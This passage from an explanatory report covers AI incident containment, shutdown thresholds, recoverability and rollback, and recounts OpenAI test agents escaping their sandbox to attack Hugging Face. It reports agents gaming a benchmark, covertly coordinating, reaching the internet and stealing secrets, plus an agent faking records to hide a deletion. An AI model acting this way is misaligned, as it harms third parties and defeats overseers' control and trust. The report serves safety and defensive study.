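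| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Several countries disconnect shared infrastructure together | Authorities shut down power, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse |

Revoking the shop's credential, disconnecting Knight's trading program and ending the processes on Yue's computer would all belong in class 0. Gruetzemacher warns that class 0 incidents can still be serious. In his example, an agent in a data centre spreads malware by exploiting previously unknown security flaws. Its operators detect this and shut the agent down, but the malware has already done considerable damage.

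He expects a large jump between classes 0 and 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Class 1 measures also work only if the authorities can reach the infrastructure the system is using. A capable adversary might have moved to consumer devices that nobody can switch off centrally.

The proposal is least settled on class 2. Gruetzemacher lists international shutdowns among the circuit breakers for accidents, but writes that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable at this level because a false alarm would do so much damage. He suggests, though, that a breaker with an extreme threshold might be useful if people have lost the ability to order a shutdown themselves. Such a breaker would have to be in place beforehand, so people would live with the risk of a false alarm for years to guard against a situation that might never arise.

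### What a stop costs

Even a reliable detector can raise mostly false alarms if real incidents are rare. Suppose a program monitors a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are harmful and would each do $10,000 of damage. It catches all ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless sessions, or about 1,000 a day, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm pauses one session at a cost of $5, the pauses cost about $5,000 a day and prevent $100,000 of damage. If each alarm instead shut down a whole service at a cost of $10,000, the shutdowns would cost about $10 million a day and prevent the same damage.

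As with checking an agent's commands, a stop is worth making when the probability of a real incident exceeds the cost of the stop divided by the harm it would prevent. If shutting down a cloud region costs $200 million and could prevent $10 billion of harm, responders should act once they think the incident is more than 2% likely to be real. If a class 2 shutdown costs $4 trillion and could prevent $5 trillion of harm, they would need to be more than 80% sure. These figures are invented, but they show why evidence good enough to justify a small stop may be far too weak to justify a large one.

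Gruetzemacher expects a class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for an imminent loss of human power over the future, and require very high confidence and the highest political authorisation. The formula gives a lower threshold when the harm to be prevented is that large, but responders would then be accepting a near-certain catastrophe to avoid an uncertain one. He concedes that they may be unable to reach high confidence quickly. In the model, the time they spend gathering evidence counts as decision time, and the system keeps doing harm throughout. He also argues that societies better prepared for shutdowns could justify ordering them sooner.

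His rule for choosing a class is that the response should do roughly as much damage as the incident. Taken literally, this counts damage that has already happened, which a shutdown can't prevent. Responders need to estimate the harm still to come, which may be much smaller or larger than the harm so far and is much harder to measure.

### Removing the cause before restarting

Knight's staff tried to fix the fault before containing it. If they had disconnected the program first, the same mistake with the seven servers would have caused no trades, and a test might have revealed it before they reconnected.

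Once responders contain a system, they face pressure to lift the containment quickly, because every hour of interrupted service costs money. But many programs restart automatically when power or a network connection returns, so a cause that responders have missed can start the harm again, as the shop's nightly job would have done.

Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode", which allows diagnostic checks but not normal operations, until people have verified that the threat is gone. He would automate these checks as far as possible. A contained adversarial system might still be running and might try to deceive or persuade the people examining it, so the checks can't rely on its account of what it has done.

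Leaving the containment in place indefinitely would avoid the need to remove the cause, and replacing the affected equipment would make it almost certain that the system was gone. Gruetzemacher thinks people are unlikely to accept either unless an incident has brought them close to an existential catastrophe. In a less extreme case, they will have to decide how sure they need to be that the system is gone before they restart.

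### When responders do not know the cause

Under Gruetzemacher's approach, responders need to know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial to choose between a circuit breaker and escalation. He acknowledges that he has not worked out how they would tell which it is. This may be very hard, since he also describes accidents in which many AI systems' combined behaviour would look like an adversary's work.

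People can disagree about the cause even after a small incident has ended. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) counts Yue's agent among systems that are "literally going rogue" and uses the case to argue for a global halt to advanced AI development. Krueger is an AI researcher who founded an organisation that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Yue's own account of a lost instruction suggests a malfunction. As with the shop's agent, the first step was the same whatever the cause.

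The cause of a failure matters more when people decide whether to restart the system than when they stop it. Suppose a circuit breaker has paused an agent that runs a company's deliveries, and each hour of the pause costs $10,000. A quick check takes one hour and a thorough one takes 20. If the failure was an accident, the quick check is enough, and the thorough one wastes $190,000. If the agent is adversarial, restarting it after the quick check causes $10 million of damage. The company should therefore do the thorough check if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the agent is adversarial. It can assume an accident when it stops the agent automatically, then keep the agent stopped in case it is adversarial until it knows more.

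This combination works for small stops but has two problems with larger or more capable systems. An adversarial system that has learned a breaker's threshold could keep its activity just below it, so responders also need ways to detect harm that don't depend on a fixed limit. And at classes 1 and 2, stopping first and investigating later may itself do enormous damage. Responders then need some idea of the cause before they act, because separating two systems might end an accident, while stopping an adversary might require shutting down a whole network.

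RAND, a US research organisation, has used exercises to study such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants played senior US national security officials who had to diagnose what the attack meant for the country, discuss possible responses and recommend one. Exercises like this can show how officials might reason under pressure, but they are not evidence of how real AI systems would behave, because the scenario's designers chose what the agents did.

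### Warning signs and preparation

Governments and AI developers have not agreed on how they would handle such an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, found gaps that affect each of the three delays in the model:

- Detection: There is no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and people can run and modify open-source models with little oversight.
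- Decision: Developers' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation, and there is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- Halting: Ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are necessary but may not be enough. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises, and fast, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory incident reporting. Clear thresholds and practised procedures would probably have helped Knight, whose staff saw the problem but did not know when to disconnect. Somani and colleagues don't estimate how much time each measure would save, so their report is little help in choosing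 between them.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, concentrate on detection. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, they adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate military attacks. Analysts list in advance the behaviour that would suggest a growing threat, then record when they observe it. The seven indicators for AI are:

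- scheming;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that gave good results in training but differs from the intended one;
- gradual drift in a system's behaviour.

They combine these into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents may occur in real use, and at level 3 they form consistent patterns. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. By level 5, people's controls, including containment, no longer work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn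 that at the most severe levels, the time between detection and the need to intervene may be too short for containment.

The levels are hard to apply to a particular case. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat the Replit deletion as a sign of deception, self-preservation and scheming, partly because the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records, which they interpret as an attempt to hide its mistake. Their description of level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, as well as measurable harm. If either is enough, the deletion belongs at level 4, where people can restore a safe state only through destructive measures. Yet they call the event isolated and quickly contained, and Lemkin's data was restored. If level 4 also requires widespread incidents, the deletion falls well below it. They don't say which criteria are required, and they take no position on which level the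 world has reached.

The indicators also work more slowly than the alarms in the model. They could show a government over months that AI systems are becoming harder to control, but they would do little to shorten a 45-minute incident. Most of the indicators concern a system's goals or honesty, and none would have detected Knight's fault. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is the closest to a practical alarm, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link it to signs that software can monitor, such as unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. Even this alarm would have had almost no time to work at PocketOS.

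### Global options

Isolating a few data centres would not stop a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Vox notes that today's large models run across multiple data centres, and that a rogue system could copy itself to any server it had access to. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary RAND study, examines three extreme responses that one country might in principle carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer told Vox that people discussing such scenarios put forward "wild options as viable possibilities".

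An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a wide area. It would affect the computers that hospitals and power grids need as well as those running the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher lists it as one way to cause a class 2 shutdown, which would itself do harm.

Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the internet particularly difficult. The internet consists of many separately owned networks in different countries, and a shutdown would also cut off many of the people trying to coordinate the response. Gruetzemacher replies that responders would not need to shut down the whole internet to disrupt a rogue system. But he expects the system would probably keep spreading somewhere, so a partial shutdown might gain time without ending the incident.

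The AI tools might do less collateral damage, but nobody has shown that they would work. One would hunt for copies of the rogue system and destroy them. Another, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply rapidly and compete with the rogue system for computing resources, though he is unsure whether it could do so effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for neutralising the rogue system than for containing it, because they would not immediately cut it off from the infrastructure it needs. He also expects that a hunting AI would have to be about as unconstrained as its target. People would then be giving a second AI system very broad authority during an emergency, and would need a way to stop that one too.

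## Which damage can be undone

Stopping a system does not undo the damage it has already done. Whether people can repair that damage depends on what the system did, what they prepared beforehand, and how much time and money they allow. Two people can agree on the facts of a failure but disagree about whether it is recoverable, because they would allow different amounts of time or money for the repair.

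### A definition of recoverability

Such disagreements are easier to settle if people state their limits. A state is recoverable, relative to a set of acceptable states, a time limit, a budget and a required probability, if some available course of action reaches an acceptable state within the time and budget with at least that probability. In symbols, a state s is recoverable if

max over π of P(reach A within time T at a cost of at most B, starting from s and following π) ≥ p

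Here A is the set of acceptable states, p is the required probability, and π is any course of action available to the people making the repair. Reversibility is the strict case in which A contains only the state that existed before the action.

Suppose the invented shop loses its database at midday, after a busy morning. It has three options:

- Restoring last night's backup takes four hours, costs $500 and works 99% of the time, but the morning's orders are missing.
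- Restoring the backup and then rebuilding the morning's orders from payment records takes three days, costs $6,000 and works 95% of the time.
- Hiring a firm to recover the deleted data from the disk takes a day, costs $40,000 and works 70% of the time.

| Acceptable state | Time limit | Budget | Required probability | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every order on record | 1 week | $10,000 | 90% | Yes, by rebuilding the orders |
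| Every order on record | 1 day | $10,000 | 90% | No, rebuilding is too slow and the firm is too expensive |
| Every order on record | 1 week | $5,000 | 90% | No, rebuilding costs $6,000 |
| Every order on record | 1 week | $10,000 | 99% | No, rebuilding works only 95% of the time |
| Last night's records | 1 day | $10,000 | 90% | Yes, by restoring the backup |

Tightening any one limit makes the loss unrecoverable, but if the shop accepts last night's records, the loss is recoverable even within a day. Recovery depends as much on the shop's options as on the limits. Without a backup, the shop could only hire the firm, and the loss would be unrecoverable in every row.

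### Reachability in research on learning agents

Long before companies gave language models access to databases, researchers studied a narrower version of this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Many early algorithms relied on ergodicity, the assumption that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) pointed out that this assumption fails for most physical systems, such as a robot helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash on its own.

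One proposal is to choose a home state and a safety level, δ. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the learner at a random time, a return policy can bring it home with a probability of at least δ. This matches a definition of recoverability in which home is the only acceptable state and time and money are unlimited. A stricter version of δ-safety adds a time limit.

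One example is a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The learner can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees a square's height only from an adjacent square. At one point, moving east is safe with a probability of 0.8, because the way back crosses an unseen square and one of its five possible heights would block the path. A learner with δ, the required probability of being able to return, set to 1 stays away, but one with a low enough δ takes the risk.

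Caution also helped the learner explore. In a simulation of a rover on Mars, a learner with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, and a learner with δ set to 0.98 reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as the first did.

In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the learner knows that a return route exists but not which of two routes it is, so no single plan is sure to work. They count entering such a state as unsafe. Crane was in a similar position after the PocketOS deletion. A copy of his data existed, but for more than a day nobody could tell him whether he could have it back. A course of action is therefore "available" only if people can choose it with the knowledge they have.

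Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists can take an impractical amount of computing, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter test that is easier to compute but rejects some safe moves. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later achieved similar guarantees with less computing, for environments where each action has a predictable result.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns two policies, one to perform the task and another, the reset policy, to return the environment to its starting condition. Before each action, the system estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. In the simplest version, this estimate is the probability that a reset would succeed. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system drops the action and the reset policy takes over.

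The experiments used grid worlds with traps that the learner can leave only with outside help, called a hard reset. In one grid, two goals give the same reward but one is a trap, and the reset policy steered the learner away from it. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. The method can't prevent every failure, because the system also has to learn the estimates, which may be wrong about unfamiliar states.

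*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes problems with making the starting state the target. A learner that must always be able to return to the start can never make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. In the paper's sushi grid world, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. A learner that loses reward for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Measuring only whether the start is still reachable also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

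Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states an action puts out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability of getting from state x to state y. (They also use a version that favours shorter routes.) The penalty for an action is

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the learner had done nothing at that step. Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. If the learner breaks one vase, the four states in which that vase is intact become unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8. If it breaks all three at once, seven states become unreachable and the penalty is 7/8.

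In one grid world, the learner has to push a box out of its way. If it pushes the box into a corner, the box stays there for good. If it pushes the box to the side, it can move the box back but ends up on the wrong side of it. Neither move lets the learner return to the exact starting state, so a penalty for making that state unreachable treats the two moves alike. Relative reachability penalises pushing the box into the corner more.

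In experiments on these small grids, relative reachability avoided the problems Krakovna and colleagues had identified, though they do not claim it is a complete solution. The measure gives odd results for large amounts of damage. The penalty for breaking one vase is already a half and no penalty can exceed one, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The measure also counts every state equally, whether or not anyone cares about it. Turner and colleagues developed relative reachability into a measure called attainable utility, which compares how well the learner could still pursue various goals.

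These methods learned from practice or planned with a model of the environment. A company can't let an agent repeatedly delete its live database to learn which deletions it can recover from. Much of the recent work on language model agents therefore classifies actions in advance.

### Three kinds of action

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, sort agents' actions into three groups:

- Reversible: people or software can restore the earlier state. An agent's edit to a private file is reversible if someone saved a snapshot, a copy of the file at a particular moment.
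- Compensable: a further action leads to a state that people accept as a substitute, at a limited cost. After a refund, the customer has the money back, but both transactions stay on record and the shop may have paid a fee.
- Irreversible: no later action restores the earlier state or makes up for the change. Disclosing a secret is usually irreversible, and a death always is.

Whether damage counts as reversible depends on the limits people set. *Revisable by Design* (2026), for example, counts an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but too expensive. For disclosures, it also depends on what was disclosed. If an agent publishes a password, the leak may do no lasting harm as long as the owner changes the password before anyone uses it. There is no similar fix for a published medical record, because the patient's medical history can't be changed.

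*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever makes the repair must already have the authority to write that state back. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The shop's account-closure emails fail the third requirement as soon as customers receive them, even if the shop can restore every record.

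They also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. According to these labels, about 62% of the tools have no outside effect and 21.5% are irreversible. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI system, the new ratings matched only 75 and were more severe for 67, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many tools are irreversible. Some of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change before anyone reversed it.

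A tool's name is also a poor guide to what people can recover. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text from a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored it from an editor with formatting.

### Snapshots, logs and compensating actions

Restoring a snapshot is the simplest repair, because people can do it without knowing exactly what went wrong. But it also discards everything that happened after the snapshot, including legitimate work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed in a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the later work in all four versions of the test. A merging procedure removed the agent's edit and kept the other one. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person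 to resolve.

The sushi example has the same problem. The starting state is a poor target for recovery if other people have acted since. A better target is the state that would exist now if the error had never happened.

Restoring data to its state before an error usually requires a transaction log, which records every change in order. People can start from an old snapshot and replay the changes up to the error, or start from the present and reverse the changes they don't want. Many databases write each change to the log before carrying it out, so that a crash can't leave an unrecorded change. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends such logs for work done by AI agents, along with data stores that keep old versions and read-only backups.

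Reversing a payment that has reached another company requires a compensating action, such as a refund, because neither a snapshot nor a log can take it back. *Sagas*, a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, sets out how to organise such actions. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with one that compensates for it. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer's card, reserves a sofa and tries to book a delivery van. If no van is available, the software releases the sofa and then refunds the card. It compensates for the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

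Several research groups have adapted sagas for AI agents. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) generates the compensating actions while it plans a job. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses a log to establish what the agent did, then compensates for each action, starting with the newest, so that recovery doesn't rely on the agent's own reasoning.

A compensating action can fail, and other agents may already have relied on the mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this an unsolved problem when several agents work at once. If one agent wrongly adds ten sofas to the shop's stock records and another sells three of them, correcting the records still leaves three customers without the sofas they bought. The shop then also has to compensate those customers.

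### How reversible actions add up to an irreversible loss

Operators can restore a deleted live database from its backup, or replace a deleted backup by copying the live database, but they lose the data if an agent deletes both. Someone who assessed each deletion separately, assuming the other copy was still in place, would approve both.

Kang and colleagues score a sequence of actions by its weakest step, so a single irreversible action gives the whole sequence a score of zero. This rule catches the second deletion only if that deletion's score reflects the loss of the first copy. Their system can check conditions against the current state, but a person has to write them first.

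Small chances of failure also accumulate. If an agent makes 1,000 changes, and people have an independent 99.9% chance of undoing each one, they have only about a 37% chance of undoing them all. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a learner makes a risky first move. One way of continuing is safe at a level of 0.8, while another repeats a risky action until the learner is certain to be trapped. They therefore define safety for a whole policy rather than for individual actions.

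An agent can also use up the means of recovery. Suppose a document service keeps the last 100 versions of each file, and an agent saves 150 small edits. Each edit was reversible when the agent made it, but together they pushed the original out of the version history.

Damage can also become permanent because there is too little time to repair all of it. Suppose an agent wrongly charges 10,000 customers, a refund takes a clerk three minutes, and the payment company allows refunds for 30 days. Two clerks who work eight hours a day, every day, can make 9,600 refunds in that time, so 400 customers don't get a refund before the deadline. If a circuit breaker had stopped the agent after 9,000 charges, the clerks could have refunded all of them in time.

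### A database deleted at 15:00

Organisations that plan for data loss usually set two limits. The recovery point objective is how much recent work they are prepared to lose, measured as time before the failure. The recovery time objective is how long they are prepared to go without the system. In the definition of recoverability, the recovery time objective is the time limit, and the recovery point objective helps determine which states are acceptable.

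Suppose the shop can tolerate losing one hour of data and going six hours without its database. It takes an average of 30 orders an hour, backs up its database at 02:00 each night and needs four hours to restore a backup. At 15:00 on the 22nd of the month, an agent deletes the database. Someone notices at once, stops the agent and starts restoring the backup.

With only the nightly backup from 02:00, the shop loses 13 hours of data, or about 390 orders. The database is back at 19:00, within the recovery time objective, but the shop has missed its recovery point objective by 12 hours.

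Now suppose the shop also sends a continuous log of changes to a separate machine, with a delay of up to a minute. It restores the backup by 19:00, then replays the day's changes from the log until 20:00. The shop waits an hour longer but loses at most a minute of changes instead of 13 hours. The staff have to stop the replay just before the deletion, or it will delete the database again.

In the worst case, the agent's credential also gives access to the backups and the log, and the agent deletes them too. The only other copy is on a disk that someone put in a drawer at 02:00 on the 1st. Restoring from it takes four hours, and the 21 days and 13 hours of data recorded since then, about 15,500 orders, are lost.

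| Arrangement | Data lost | Downtime | One-hour recovery point met? | Six-hour recovery time met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 13 hours | 4 hours | No | Yes |
| Nightly backup and continuous log | Up to 1 minute | 5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Agent deletes both; disk in the drawer survives | 21 days, 13 hours | 4 hours | No | Yes |
| Agent deletes both; no other copy | Everything | No restoration possible | No | No |

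Restoring from the disk in the drawer meets the recovery time objective, even though the shop has lost three weeks of orders. PocketOS was in a similar position when it resumed work from a three-month-old backup. A company that tracks only how quickly its systems return could record such a restoration as a success.

The shop was also fairly lucky with the time of day. If the agent had deleted the database at 01:59, a nightly backup would have lost almost 24 hours of data, so nightly backups can't guarantee a recovery point objective shorter than a day. If nobody had noticed the deletion for two and a half hours, the shop with the log would have missed its six-hour target. Downtime includes the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do, so a six-hour objective with a five-hour restoration leaves only one hour for both.

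A second database that immediately copies every change helps if a machine breaks, but not if data is deleted, because it copies the deletion too. Backups have to be kept for longer than it might take to notice an error. If an agent changes a few prices wrongly each night and the shop keeps its backups for a week, every backup contains wrong prices after eight days.

In this example, the easiest way to limit the loss to a minute of data is to give the AI system a credential that can't delete the backups or the log.

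### Undo and rollback for AI agents

Rolling back an AI agent can mean removing recent text from its context, the material the model works from, or reversing its changes to the outside world. Removing the text lets the agent continue as if the last few steps had not happened. *Revisable by Design* points out that this is always possible, whereas changes to the outside world can be reversed only in part. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) adds that correcting the agent's information does not repair what it has already changed.

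*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rolls back both the agent's context and the files in its workspace. The agent chooses an earlier checkpoint, the software restores it, and the agent continues with a short note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without the system and 87.8% with it. The researchers also took 50 runs in which an agent had become stuck and let it try again from the same point. It finished the task in 8% of cases by carrying on and in 30% by rewinding.

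A partial rollback can be worse than no rollback. When an agent's context was rolled back but its files were not, its success rate fell to 43.9%, well below that of an agent that never rewound. A likely reason is that the agent's context no longer matched its files.

These results measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and they apply only to files in a workspace. The system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Cordon* (2026), another system for undoing file changes, took a median of about four milliseconds to roll back in 15 trials, so speed is not the obstacle.

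Rolling back an agent can cause new errors outside the workspace. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) identifies five ways a legitimate rollback can go wrong, including outside effects that nobody recorded. If an agent pays a supplier and the software then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related problem, in which an outside service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. It ran each task once normally and once with this fault. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault on only 46.7% of the tasks they could complete normally. With two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, simply retrying the request succeeded in about 21% of such cases and often carried out the same action twice.

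Most of this problem could be fixed outside the model. A service can give each request a unique key and ignore any repeat with the same key. When Sah and colleagues added this protection to every service in the test, the commercial models recovered 97% of the time and caused no duplicates.

On four tasks where a fault interrupted a change halfway through, neither retrying nor using keys for individual requests ever led to a recovery. Checking the outside system before retrying worked 26% of the time, and all the successes came from one task. The researchers introduced these faults deliberately, so the results show how well agents cope with unreliable services, not how well they undo their own mistakes.

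The fallback is to stop an agent before it does something that people can't undo. Kang and colleagues' system blocks any action that it can't find an adequate way to reverse or compensate for. They tested it with six models on three kinds of customer service work. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and work, and the strongest model did worse on all three. The scores don't measure how much harm the blocks prevented, but they suggest that the system also blocked useful actions.

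Waghmare and Sufi instead require a person to approve risky actions. In recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. The rules would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data. The whole improvement came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data.

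*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one session to the next, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Undoing effects on the outside world is even rarer.

It may also be unwise to leave repairs to the agent that made the mistake. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a folder that did not exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the change, the repair failed because the agent still assumed the folder existed and looked for the files there. To get the files back, the user would have needed a copy made before the agent started and stored where the agent could not change it.

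## What real agent breaches show about containment

The Replit and PocketOS agents damaged their own users' data, and those users knew which agent was responsible. When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim may see the damage without knowing whose agent caused it, and the people who could switch the agent off may not know about it. Several AI developers disclosed breaches like this in 2026. In the best documented one, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

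### What OpenAI's agents were allowed to do

OpenAI described the test in a technical report published in August 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the public internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure everything the models could do.

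The agents could install software from an internal package store, a server that keeps copies of software packages, and many of them shared one credential for it. The store gave them more authority than OpenAI realised. They used the store to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

OpenAI had given the agents no authority over Hugging Face. The agents got in by using credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Listing every credential on the agents' machines would not have revealed either route. Once an agent can reach the internet, its authority can include any credentials exposed there.

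METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a shared message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

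The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, many of them at the same time, and shared what they learned with each other. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

Accounts of the motive differ. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that a scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without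 attacking anyone.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents had obtained administrator access to the package store the day before.

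The agents then used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control, so they took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They built a replacement, blocked the flaws they had found and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), about three hours after the start of the earliest new run that METR examined.

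OpenAI contained the agents on 5 July but removed only part of the cause. It closed the routes they had used, then gave the same kind of impossible task to similar agents, which found other routes. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet recognise the significance of the communication between agents.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. They may have been hard to interpret at the time, because a test of hacking skill looks like hacking even when it stays within bounds. The June alert could have looked like a slightly untidy test, but that explanation was much weaker by 5 July, because responders had found an administrator account that nobody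 had authorised.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained secrets from Hugging Face's live systems, and at 16:07 an agent ran its own command there for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers.

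At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, though it did not examine the ends of their runs to confirm this. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stoppage was not a response to it.

The remaining agents still did serious damage. At 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after most of the others had stopped, they downloaded private source code from Hugging Face. Stopping most of a group of agents may therefore do little to limit harm if the rest still have the credentials the group collected.

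Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security signals, and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to get them removed from a customer's system on Modal that they had taken over as a base. The last action that Hugging Face recovered from the logs was at 14:14 that day. If it had locked the agents out 14 hours earlier, it would probably have kept its source code private.

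The attack took place largely over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the weekend may have delayed the response, although the company does not say so.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

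Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that agents make ordinary security weaknesses harder for defenders to deal with. A human attacker could have used the same flaws, but agents can try more approaches and replace failed ones faster. They also leave much more evidence for defenders to sort through.

### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

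At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets that OpenAI had stored, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying server. They read the secrets at 14:43, so stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would have kept the secrets safe from them. As at Knight Capital, much of the harm came after the first alert, while the systems kept running.

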